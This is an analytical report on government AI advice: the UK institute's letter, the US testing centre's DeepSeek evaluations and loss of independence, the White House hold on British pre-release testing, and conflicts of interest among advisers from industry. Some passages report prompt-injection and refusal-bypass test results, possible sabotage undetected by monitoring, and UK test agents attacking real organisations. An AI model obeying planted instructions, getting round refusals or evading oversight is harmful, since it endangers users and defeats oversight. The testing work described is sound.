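Google DeepMind has also given more than one account. Its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains in an interview published on 29 November, the date on the institute's letter. He may have been using the term loosely, or things may have changed since the October report. Either way, "evidence that this is accelerating development" and "highly uncertain" both seem fair descriptions of what was public.

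### Did the letter lead events or follow them?

The letter raised AI-accelerated AI research after others had already done so. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research. According to Martin's *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, self-improving AI was at the centre of public debate by mid-September. METR's assessment came out more than three weeks before the letter, and Byrne's own committee published a report on AI safety about two weeks before it.

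The institute had been studying the subject for much longer. In August 2024 it published interviews, which it had paid the research group Epoch AI to conduct, with AI researchers about the automation of their work. In May 2026 it published a report on whether AI systems would become harder to oversee. So it asked both of the letter's main questions early. It may also have warned ministers in private well before November, but the public record doesn't show whether it did.

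The letter's warning about the loss of oversight may turn out to have been early, since oversight hasn't been lost on the scale the directors fear. But the passages Burnham quoted give no date or probability, and "could advance faster" is compatible with almost any outcome. The directors could have written, "we think there is a 30% chance that by the end of 2027 our monitoring will miss most serious sabotage by a leading model." That would have been just as honest about the uncertainty, and someone could have checked it.

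The letter also probably didn't change Burnham's mind. He had promised in September to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda, and told MPs he had taken "considerable advice" before speaking. A government doesn't usually produce four principles and a Cabinet committee overnight. More likely, the letter gave official scientific support to a decision he had mostly made. That is a normal use of advice, and publishing the letter at least let MPs compare his words with his advisers'.

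### Does the companies' alarm count as industry framing?

Much of the alarm about self-improving AI came from inside the industry, and some of it was worded much like the letter. *Pacing the Frontier* warned of AI development accelerating "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". Its signatories included the chief scientist of OpenAI and a co-founder of Anthropic.

This is partly industry framing, by the definition used for the other channels. The companies helped make self-improving AI the main question, and they own most of the evidence about it. As one remedy, Burnham said that developers should "concentrate these models in the hands of good actors". Whatever Burnham intended, that would favour Anthropic and OpenAI over their open-weight competitors, because a company can control who uses its models much more easily if it keeps them on its own servers than if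 it lets anyone download them.

Other facts fit this explanation poorly. The July statement asked for the means to slow AI development, which is an odd request from employees with shares in AI companies if they are only trying to impress investors. It came from individuals, and the companies had competing incentives that Martin thought could make a slowdown unlikely. Burnham's four principles did not include slowing down. The company leaders he consulted may not have told him the same thing, since Hassabis's company had reported the month before that it saw no significant speed-up.

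Some of the alarm came from people with little to gain from it. In September, 42 mathematicians, all fellows or foreign members of the Royal Society, expressed "extreme concern" at the pace of AI in the *Open Letter to Paul Nurse*, the society's president. They said that none of them had any significant involvement with AI companies. Mathematicians can judge for themselves how good the models have become at mathematics, though they have no special knowledge of how AI companies work.

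The institute is in a better position than the mathematicians because it has its own tests and its own incident. These support the judgment that oversight is fragile, but they are much weaker evidence of how fast the companies' research is going. To judge that, the institute needs data on staff time, computing power and experiments that only the companies have. The institute is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. If those standards give government testers a right to the data that METR saw, the directors will be able to check the companies' account of the speed-up before passing it on to the prime minister.

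## The US testing centre and its ties to the White House

Most of the companies that the British institute depends on are American, and the US government has its own testers. They work in a small centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. The centre has had three names since late 2023. In 2026 it lost two directors and stopped publishing its results, and the White House asked the centre's staff to report to it informally.

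### From "safety" to "super intelligence"

The Biden administration announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at the summit where Britain launched its own. The institute was to develop tests for dangerous abilities in frontier models and write guidance for companies. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. Later that year it and the British institute jointly tested one model from each company and published the results.

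All of this was voluntary, so the institute could not demand a model or delay its release. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, contrasts this with car safety, where a federal agency crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and sets national standards.

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that national security had served as a pretext for censorship and regulation. Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, describes the change as a shift in emphasis from safety towards standards and innovation. The centre kept testing American models by agreement. Under Trump's AI Action Plan, it also had to evaluate frontier models from China and publish the results. The plan required it to assess the state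 of international competition in AI, how widely people were adopting foreign systems, and whether adversaries could use those systems to spread influence.

The centre took its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after Trump's "super intelligence" order of September 2026. Nothing public suggests that its task changed. Some experts think the new term is more aspirational than accurate, according to Terrill (2026), in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*. The label is awkward for a testing body, since testers ought to find out whether a system deserves it.

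The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. If each technical employee costs $250,000 a year, including overheads, the centre's whole budget would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. The US government probably spends more than $10 million a year on testing AI, because the National Security Agency (NSA) also tests models and its budget is secret.

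### How far behind was DeepSeek?

The centre's best public work is probably its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The centre tested the model in April 2026 and published the results on 1 May in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*. The centre concluded that the model was the most capable Chinese one it had tested and trailed the American frontier by about eight months.

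The testers used nine sets of tasks in five subjects. These are the scores for DeepSeek and two of the American models:

| Subject | Test | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 285 difficult security challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Software | Fixing faults in real programs (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Software | Rewriting tools in another programming language (PortBench) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
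| Science | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Maths | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Maths | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Maths | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 96% |

The centre combined the scores using a method borrowed from school examinations. The method treats each model as a student with ability *θ* and each task as a question with difficulty *δ*. The probability that the model solves the task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)), so a model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results.

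On the centre's scale, each additional 200 points of ability triples a model's odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and DeepSeek scored 800. The 460-point gap between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek multiplies the odds by about 12.5, so GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek solves half the time. The centre also plotted the abilities of 35 models against their release dates to convert differences in score into months. DeepSeek scored close to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

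In its own technical report, however, DeepSeek rated V4 about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old. There are good reasons to trust the centre more. It chose its tests before seeing any results, so it couldn't pick the ones that made DeepSeek look bad. Two of the tests, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, used questions that DeepSeek was unlikely to have trained on. The centre also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on one science test to check that it was running the model properly.

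Still, the eight-month figure depends on how the centre weighted the tests. DeepSeek beat Opus 4.6 on four of the nine, including all three in maths, and fell well behind on hacking, PortBench and abstract reasoning. The centre gave each subject equal weight, however many tests it contained, so the three tests on which DeepSeek did worst make up half the total weight. Opus 4.6 leads by about 5 percentage points in a plain average of the nine scores, and by about 8 when they are averaged by subject.

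Neither average is the correct one. The maths tests were also too easy to separate the best models, which is a reason to give them less weight. But DeepSeek's hacking score alone counts for a fifth of the total, and the centre estimated it from only some of the 285 challenges. The centre also capped how much computing each model could use on the longer tasks, and the UK institute later found that such caps change how capable agents seem. "Roughly six to ten months" might have been a better summary for an official who had to act on it.

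### Did competition with China shape the tests?

The centre's first report on DeepSeek, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, came out in September 2025. Competition with China clearly determined its subject, because the Action Plan had ordered work on Chinese models. Lutnick said in a statement released with the report that "American AI dominates", and he described the report as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI".

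That report compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Some of the tests would make sense for a model from any country. In one, the testers planted malicious instructions in the material an AI agent was working on. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow them as agents built on leading American models. In another, which used a common trick for getting round a model's refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

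One test reflects the competition more closely. The centre counted how often each model repeated misleading claims favoured by the Chinese Communist Party, and found that DeepSeek's models did so four times as often as the American ones. It is reasonable for a government to want to know this, but the test covered only Chinese propaganda, so it couldn't detect an American slant.

The centre's reporting seems more honest than Lutnick's statement might suggest. In 2025 it reported that an American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. In May 2026 it included a finding it could easily have left out, that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of the seven tests it could compare.

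So competition seems to have influenced which questions the centre asked more than how it answered them. That can still mislead officials. Someone who read only the two DeepSeek reports would know how far ahead American companies were, but not whether their leading models were dangerous, which the institute's founders had set out to learn. The centre did look for flaws in American models. In September 2025, OpenAI said that the centre had found two serious security holes in its ChatGPT agent. But OpenAI disclosed those itself, after fixing them, while the government announced the flaws in DeepSeek's models.

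AI companies also use the framing of a race with China, according to Wei and colleagues' interviewees. The president had made that framing official policy, so the centre didn't need a company to suggest it, but it could affect what officials learn in much the same way.

The eight-month figure has some value as a forecast. If the lag held, a Chinese model as capable as GPT-5.5 would appear around the end of 2026. That prediction is specific enough to check, unlike most of the advice from the other channels, but the centre presented the figure as a measurement and left readers to infer the forecast.

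### Two directors gone by July

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the centre. He stayed only a few days, and there are two accounts of why he left.

The department says it chose someone else while Burns was still completing the formalities of joining, and thanked him (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). Other reports say the White House forced him out. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI* cites a Washington Post report that officials asked for his resignation once the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the administration. PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* gives the same reason, citing The Hill, and says he was forced out four days after he started.

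The second version is more convincing. Two news organisations reported it, and the department's account gives no reason for the change of mind. It would also mean that nobody had checked very carefully, because Burns's public LinkedIn profile listed Anthropic as his employer since December 2024. None of these accounts describes his time at OpenAI as a problem, and Trump had just filled his science council with technology executives. The objection therefore seems to have been to Anthropic rather than to industry ties in general.

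The job went to Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and then spent nearly four years at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government. He was a politically safe choice and knew how federal science works, but he had not come from a company that builds frontier models.

Fall resigned in July, after about three months. The administration gave no reason, according to NDTV's *US AI Safety Agency Head Chris Fall Resigns After Three Months*. A Commerce official told Axios that the department had always meant the appointment to be temporary (*Scoop*, 2026). Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering who had become director of NIST three weeks earlier, took over as acting head. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but in November Raman still held both jobs.

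There were other signs that the centre was losing influence. A few days before Fall's resignation became public, the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws, and did not name the centre among the agencies developing it.

### The reports stop

The DeepSeek evaluation was apparently one of the centre's last public reports. On 9 June the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House, increasingly concerned about national security, was reining in the centre. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote about the news reports on 26 June to two White House officials: Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and Michael Kratsios, who runs the Office of Science and Technology Policy.

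In his letter, Senator Budd asked for the centre to be allowed to continue its work and publish as much of it as possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that open findings help other researchers, and praised the centre for showing publicly how Chinese models compared with American ones.

An executive order of 2 June had already made much of the testing secret. It told the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cyber security agency to develop a classified measure of advanced models' hacking ability. A model that scores above a classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks the developer for up to 30 days' access before the first chosen partners receive the model, though the developer can refuse.

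The NSA's director helps set the threshold and also decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no outsider can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which take no money from AI companies, check the assessments.

Some secrecy is reasonable. A detailed report on what a new model can break into would help the people most likely to misuse it, and the NSA knows far more about real attacks than NIST does. Classified findings can still reach the president, so the end of publication doesn't show that the advice got worse. But the DeepSeek report included a hacking score but no instructions for hacking, and the centre could have kept publishing results at that level of detail. Without published results, outsiders can't tell whether the centre foresaw any of the later jumps in ability.

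### Closer to the president

In October the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites The Information, adds that six months earlier Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the centre. A White House official blamed problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally.

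Critics fear that the White House will politicise the centre's judgments, and that officials could change or tone down its findings to suit the technology industry. They have some reason to worry, because Trump has asked technology companies to police themselves and has put several of their leaders on his science council. A tester who finds a serious flaw in a popular American model now has to report it to officials whose policy is to let American companies move fast.

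The pressure could also work the other way. The White House reportedly removed a director over his connection with Anthropic, so testers might feel freer to criticise that company than its competitors. Officials who received only the conclusions would struggle to detect either bias.

Others argue that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The argument has some merit, because careful work is of little use to a government if nobody senior reads it, and a centre without a permanent director has no one to fight for its budget. OpenAI had also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. But the budget was still $10 million according to the AP story, so the extra money had yet to arrive.

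Britain moved its own institute into the prime minister's office in July, but the institute continued to publish, and the prime minister released its letter in full. Its critics can therefore compare what the testers wrote with what ministers said. The American centre had already stopped publishing when it moved closer to the White House. Without published findings, outsiders lack the easiest way to notice if someone has toned one down.

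The centre is also vulnerable to staff changes because it reports to individuals instead of through a department. On 19 November the White House dismissed Cairncross and picked the Pentagon's chief information officer to replace him, according to *White House fires cyber director in wake of outages, sources say* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

### Seventeen days without the British

By then, Cairncross's office had also interfered with another country's advice. In early September, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to a limited group of customers without first submitting it to the UK's AI Security Institute. This was the first time Anthropic had done so with a model, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). The company said that only some US organisations could use the model, and that it was working with the US government to widen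 access at home and abroad.

On 22 September, Trump met Burnham at the UN in New York. That day Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (Kelly, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with the British institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

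A senior US official gave Politico two reasons for the policy (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The first was that the administration wanted to make sure US systems were secure before it let partners have the models. The second was "Because they're American companies". The official said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out".

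The practical reason is somewhat persuasive. If a new model can find unknown flaws in software that federal agencies use, those agencies will want time to fix them, and each additional organisation with access to the model increases the risk of a leak. The White House could also have cited the British institute's incident in July, when AI agents in its tests attacked real organisations, but the reported justification doesn't mention it.

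The claim about longstanding policy is harder to accept, since the British had tested earlier Anthropic models before release. Perhaps the Americans had always tested first but used to finish sooner. If so, what changed was how long the British had to wait, which for Mythos 5.1 was until after the release.

The White House made this as a request, though some later reports called it an order. The companies still had good reason to comply. Earlier in the year, the administration had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. *SCOOP* (The Daily Signal, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had imposed export controls on the models because of concerns about hacking. A company that had just faced such restrictions would probably feel pressure to agree to a White House request.

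Access returned in October. The Telegraph reported on the 11th that the administration had reversed its decision, and The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) carried the news the next day. Butcher (2026) says in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, had lobbied behind the scenes for the change, which covered unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

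The reversal was reported 17 days after Politico's story. This is only the time between two news reports, because the dates of both decisions are not public. For Mythos 5.1, the gap was at least a month.

The 17-day delay did little to make the British institute's general knowledge out of date, because an ability that doubles every four months grows by only about 10% in that time. The institute could also use Opus 5.5 and the GPT-6 models once they were on sale. But it missed the chance to test them before release, ideally with the safety filters off, and to get flaws fixed before customers found them. Mythos 5.1 had no public version it could use instead. The institute had also suspended its own riskiest hacking tests until 1 October, so it couldn't have run those in the first week of the delay anyway.

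The hold also gave the US government the first look at the newest models, although its civilian testing centre was smaller and had no leader, while the institute with eight times the centre's budget waited for weeks. The NSA may have more than made up for the difference in the quality of the evidence, but it doesn't publish its results.

Until then, the debate about British testing had mostly been about whether the companies would cooperate and whether Parliament should force them to. The hold showed that one government can cut off another's access to evidence even when the companies are willing to provide it. A British law compelling access would not have solved this, because OpenAI and Anthropic would have had one government demanding the models and another asking them to refuse, and both companies have their headquarters, most of their staff and most of their computers in the United States.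 The EU's AI Office, which does have the power to compel access, could face the same conflict.

A written agreement between the two governments would protect Britain better. It could limit the American review to, for example, 14 days, after which the British would get the model automatically. Neither Butcher nor The Straits Times mentions such terms, so the White House could presumably make the same request again when the next powerful model is ready. Britain had a minister with good contacts and an institute whose work the companies valued. A smaller country that relied on the same access would have had much less to bargain with.

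## People hired or lent by AI companies

A government that loses early access to a model, as Britain did in September 2026, can still rely on what its own people know about how companies build and sell such models. Some of them learned this by working for or investing in AI companies. They enter government under four arrangements, which differ in who pays them and who directs their work.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who directs the work | Example |
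|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent hire | The government | The government | Jade Leung, formerly of OpenAI |
| Secondment | Usually the home employer, sometimes with a refund from the government | The host office, though the person will return to the home employer | A researcher from a nonprofit in the UK's science department |
| Funded fellowship | A company or foundation, often through an institute | Mostly the host office | Meta-funded AI specialists in the UK |
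| Part-time adviser | The government, or nobody | The government, while the person keeps outside jobs or investments | Matt Clifford, and US Army Reserve executives |

### Matt Clifford's shareholdings

Matt Clifford co-founded Entrepreneur First, a British firm that invests in technology startups. He was Rishi Sunak's representative to the 2023 AI Safety Summit and joined the AI Safety Institute's advisory board the day after the summit ended. In the summer of 2024 he spent six weeks leading a review for the new Labour government. The review became the AI Opportunities Action Plan. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, accepted all 50 of its recommendations in January 2025 and made Clifford his AI opportunities adviser. The role was unpaid, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Matt Clifford* (2025).

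An unpaid adviser saves the government money but has to earn a living elsewhere. The science department's register, *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* (DSIT, 2025), lists 40 companies in which Clifford had invested directly, including a maker of military AI and a firm that rents out computing power. His plan recommended a 20-fold increase in public computing for AI research by 2030, and AI investors in general could expect to gain if the government spent more on AI. The recommendation may still be right, but this potential conflict of interest is a good reason to publish the list.

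DSIT set 15 conditions for Clifford. He could not make new investments in AI and had to stay out of all public purchasing decisions. He also had to try to sell his stake in Faculty, an AI company, for no more than its value when he signed the agreement. This meant he could not profit if government policy pushed up the price. He sold the whole stake.

The public register was incomplete. Democracy for Sale's *Starmer’s top AI advisor did not declare role at Hakluyt* revealed that Clifford had joined the advisory board of a £40 million AI investment fund in June 2024, a month before he began the review. He said that the role was unpaid and that he had attended no meetings. He had apparently told the department about the fund, but the department left it out of the register. It also left out Entrepreneur First's investments, which it considered commercially sensitive. So Clifford seems to have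 told officials what they needed to know, but the public couldn't judge the conflict.

The arrangement for Ian Hogarth, the investor who chaired the government's AI taskforce in 2023, was even less open. Munby (2023), then the department's top official, told a House of Lords committee that she had gone through his holdings in detail and agreed safeguards with him. She declined to publish the agreement, again because it was commercially sensitive.

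In a television interview in June 2023, Clifford gave a warning with a timeframe, which is unusual for an adviser. He said that the models he expected within two years could create threats that killed many people. No such disaster had happened by June 2025, but his warning was about what models could do. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards for a new model because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people make biological or chemical weapons. The later Active Site trial found no significant benefit from models of that period in laboratory work, so Clifford's warning was probably premature. It is also hard to judge because he didn't say how much help from a model would count.

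### Jade Leung and what insiders know

Clifford left at the end of July 2025 for personal reasons, and Starmer replaced him with Jade Leung. Markson (2025), in *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*, reports that she had been governance lead at OpenAI until 2023, when she joined the new safety institute as its chief technology officer. According to the official notice, *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025), she would split her time between Downing Street and the institute. She reported directly to the prime minister and the science secretary.

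Leung stepped back from both full-time posts at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons. The Cabinet Office announced that she had taken a part-time fellowship at Stanford's Hoover Institution alongside her new part-time government roles. Burnham was still looking for a successor on 22 October, according to EconoTimes' *Burnham Seeks AI and Economic Advisers for Downing Street* (2026). The new adviser would cover frontier AI, its use in public services and its effects on jobs, especially for new graduates, and very few people know all three subjects well.

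Someone who has worked at a frontier company can ask about things that its published documents leave out. If a company reports that a model solves 40% of a set of hacking tasks, a former employee might ask whether the testers used the final version, how long they let it work, and whether a stronger model is already in training. People who have trained models may also know which methods are starting to work. OpenAI released o1, its first model that reasons at length before answering, in September 2024. Press reports about the project behind it appeared in November 2023, so some of the staff must have known even earlier. A minister advised by one of them might have had most of a year to prepare.

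That kind of knowledge goes out of date quickly. Leung had been away from OpenAI for about two years when Starmer appointed her. An ability that doubles every eight months grows eightfold in that time. But she had spent those years at an institute that tested new models, and that work probably kept her more up to date than anything she remembered from OpenAI. General experience lasts longer. Someone who has watched a company rush a safety test before a release will probably recognise the signs at another company five years later.

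Former employees also can't share everything they know, because their contracts usually forbid them to reveal trade secrets, even after they leave. Until May 2024, OpenAI also pressed departing staff to sign a promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. US law protects people who reveal a trade secret to an official in confidence to report a suspected crime, and a 2025 California law protects employees of the largest AI developers who report a catastrophic danger. Neither law does much for an adviser who wants to tell a minister that the next model will be far better at biology, since that improvement isn't a crime or necessarily a catastrophic danger. The adviser can still suggest that the minister ask the company about biology.

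Company leaders don't face this obstacle, because they decide what is secret. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the UK institute to a 2023 meeting between Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled them telling him that AI's abilities were accelerating and that "the pace of development was surprising even to them". They were right about the direction, but this is Sunak's memory three years later, and it doesn't include a specific ability or date. His account also means that the three companies helped persuade the government that it needed an institute, which then depended on them for access to models.

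Leung told the same newspaper that the speed of AI compared with government kept her awake at night. Her advice to Starmer and Burnham is private, so nobody outside government can say whether she foresaw particular jumps in AI capabilities or how far her years at OpenAI shaped her views. A company background can also count against an appointee. The US administration dropped Collin Burns as head of its testing centre within days, apparently because he had worked for Anthropic.

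### Has an AI company lent staff to judge models?

There seems to be no well-documented case of a frontier AI company formally lending staff to a government to judge what models can do. Governments rarely publish lists of people on secondment, so such an arrangement could have gone unnoticed.

A secondment from a nonprofit became public only because officials have to declare their relatives' interests as well as their own. Clifford declared in his register that a member of his family was a research scholar at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a nonprofit research organisation, and had recently been on secondment to DSIT. The entry gives no dates, duties or salary.

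American law makes such loans difficult for companies. The usual route for borrowing outside staff, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, covers universities, local governments and some nonprofits, but not businesses. The Pentagon has a separate exchange programme in which company employees stay on their employer's payroll, but they must not see trade secrets or other confidential information of commercial value to that employer. This would rule out most useful work on AI testing, since a Google engineer on loan could not read Anthropic's test results for an unreleased model.

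Even without such a law, Anthropic would be unlikely to send a new model to a testing team that included someone still paid by Google. Other companies would accept a hire much more readily if that person had resigned and sold any shares. That may be why the British institute has recruited people from AI companies instead of borrowing their staff.

### Executives in the Army Reserve

The closest thing to a loan from a frontier company is probably Detachment 201, a US Army Reserve unit for technology executives. In June 2025 the Army commissioned four of them as lieutenant colonels, according to the U.S. Army's *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025): Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, a former OpenAI research chief then advising Thinking Machines Lab, another AI company. They serve part-time and could keep their jobs, according to ExecutiveGov's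 *Army Unveils Executive Innovation Corps, Taps Private Sector Tech Leaders as Advisers* (2025). A month later the Army had not yet given them assignments, and Defense One's *‘Innovation Corps’ tech execs are in training, but don’t have assignments yet* (2025) found few details about how the unit would operate.

DefenseScoop's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201* (2026) reports on the second group. Its members come from the internet company Cloudflare and the investment firm Sutter Hill Ventures, and one formerly worked at Facebook's AI research arm. The article also gives the best account of the safeguards. Members must disclose their finances confidentially, take ethics training every year and stay out of any matter that affects their own financial interests. Lawyers review each task, and the law bars members from choosing suppliers.

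The rules are so strict that they can also keep the government from using an adviser's AI expertise. Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer, said that Sankar, the technology chief of Palantir, one of the best-known AI contractors, could not deal with any AI programme in his reserve role. He had instead been "very helpful on talent management". That may well be useful to the Army, but it could get such help from someone who doesn't work in AI.

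The first group also advised on munitions supply chains, placing software developers in combat units and adapting self-driving technology for aerial and maritime robots. None of the published work involved judging frontier models. According to DefenseScoop, anonymous sources told Military.com that they worried about executives with a stake in companies that sell to the military. An executive who is recused from awarding a contract can still learn what the Army will want to buy in three years. OpenAI won its Pentagon contract for frontier models in the same summer that Weil joined. Nothing suggests he had a part in that, but his financial declaration is confidential, so the public has to rely on the Army's assurance.

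Miller was also asked why the executives couldn't advise as civilians. He said it was partly because units respond differently to someone in uniform. He is probably right, but that response is also the deference to status that Kwak warned about.

### Fellows whose salaries come from outside

Meta funds fellows to work in the UK government rather than sending its own executives. In July 2025 it gave $1 million (about £739,000) to the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI and data science, for an Open Source AI Fellowship. The fellows belong to the institute and work in a government team for 12 months, according to the institute's *Open Source AI Fellowship Call 2025* (2025). Possible projects include assistants that process secret documents on the government's own computers and planning tools trained on British law.

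Meta doesn't employ the fellows and works with them through an institute, so it has little control over what any of them tells an official. Its influence comes from the choice of subject. The programme is for open-source AI, which Meta champions, as UKTN's *Meta backs $1m public sector AI scheme* (2025) pointed out. Meta (2025) argued that open models would let the government build its own tools without depending on closed systems from overseas. This argument is sound for translating intelligence documents, which shouldn't leave government computers. But a fellow who found that a closed model from Google worked better would be in an awkward position, and a department with a dozen useful tools built on open models has a practical reason to keep using those models.

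These fellows build software, and their job doesn't include judging how capable the next frontier model will be. The fellowships that drew the most criticism in Washington were closer to policy. In October 2023 Politico reported on the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that placed AI specialists in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Horizon paid some of their salaries, mainly with money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose largest donors were Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

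Critics told Politico that the fellows would draw lawmakers' attention away from present dangers, such as biased software, to remote ones, such as human extinction. They added that licences for the most powerful models, and other rules based on extreme risks, could suit OpenAI and Anthropic, to which Open Philanthropy had financial or family ties. Horizon replied that the offices chose the fellows and directed their work, and that its donors had no say in placements.

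Both sides had a point. A foundation doesn't need to instruct anyone if it can fund people who already think a subject is important, just as Meta didn't need to choose the fellows in London. But the dangers that the critics called remote seem less remote after the events of 2026, and congressional offices had few other ways to get the expertise. An office that refused fellows funded by a foundation could easily have ended up with fellows funded by companies. Two months later, Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to pay for another group of AI fellows in the Senate, through the American Association for the Advancement of Science.

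Congress could pay for such people itself. It had its own technical advisers in the Office of Technology Assessment until 1995, when it stopped funding them. In the meantime the demand has grown. In 2026 Horizon launched a faster fellowship to get experienced specialists into federal offices, citing an urgent shortage of government staff who understand AI security, according to Horizon's *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?*

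### What studies of the revolving door have found

Economists have measured the effects of people moving between government and industry, but mostly in fields older than AI. Nobody seems to have done a comparable study of AI officials, who were too few to study before 2023.

Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012) studied lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator. When the senator left Congress, the lobbyists' revenue fell by an average of 24%. The lobbyists presumably knew as much about policy as before, so clients seem to have been paying partly for access. The same could be true when AI companies hire former government advisers.

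Researchers have also tested whether officials favour possible future employers while still in office. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) found that US patent examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them. But deHaan and colleagues (2015) found mostly the opposite among 336 lawyers at the US financial regulator who worked on 284 civil cases between 1990 and 2007. Those who went on to private law firms had generally been tougher, probably because winning hard cases shows employers a lawyer's skill. There was some evidence of leniency among lawyers based in Washington.

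Fewer studies cover people who move from industry into government, as Leung did. Luechinger and Moser (2014) looked at how a company's share price changed when a US president nominated someone connected with it to a senior Pentagon job. The price rose more than overall market movements would explain, while those of close competitors did not. Investors evidently expected the company to benefit, but the study can't show whether the official favoured it.

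The results suggest that the incentives depend on what the next employer wants. AI companies need people who can find flaws in models, so a tester who finds a dangerous one becomes more attractive to them. Testers may therefore resemble the financial regulator's lawyers. A prime minister's adviser has contacts and knowledge of government plans, which seem closer to what the lobbyists sold. If so, waiting periods matter more for advisers than for testers.

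### Clifford joins Anthropic

In September 2026, 13 months after he stopped advising Starmer, Clifford joined Anthropic to manage its international affairs. He was still chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on ambitious research, much of it involving AI. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* reported that ARIA had a commercial licence with Anthropic, which made ARIA a customer of his new employer.

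Anthropic said that ARIA and the business ministry had agreed to the arrangement. Clifford would stay out of anything involving Anthropic, and ARIA's executives would continue to make the purchasing decisions (Figueiredo, *Anthropic insists job for UK innovation agency chair won't cause any conflict*, 2026). Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called the arrangement a "clear conflict of interest" in a letter to the AI minister and asked whether the government thought any conflict was too serious for recusal to solve (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

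Clifford resigned three days later, saying he didn't want his new job to distract from ARIA's work. He agreed to stay until 6 November, with safeguards, while the government looked for a replacement, according to *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (Jones, 2026). In a letter, *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (Business and Trade Committee, 2026), Liam Byrne asked ministers to publish their assessment of the conflict and to say whether they would review the rules on moves to technology companies.

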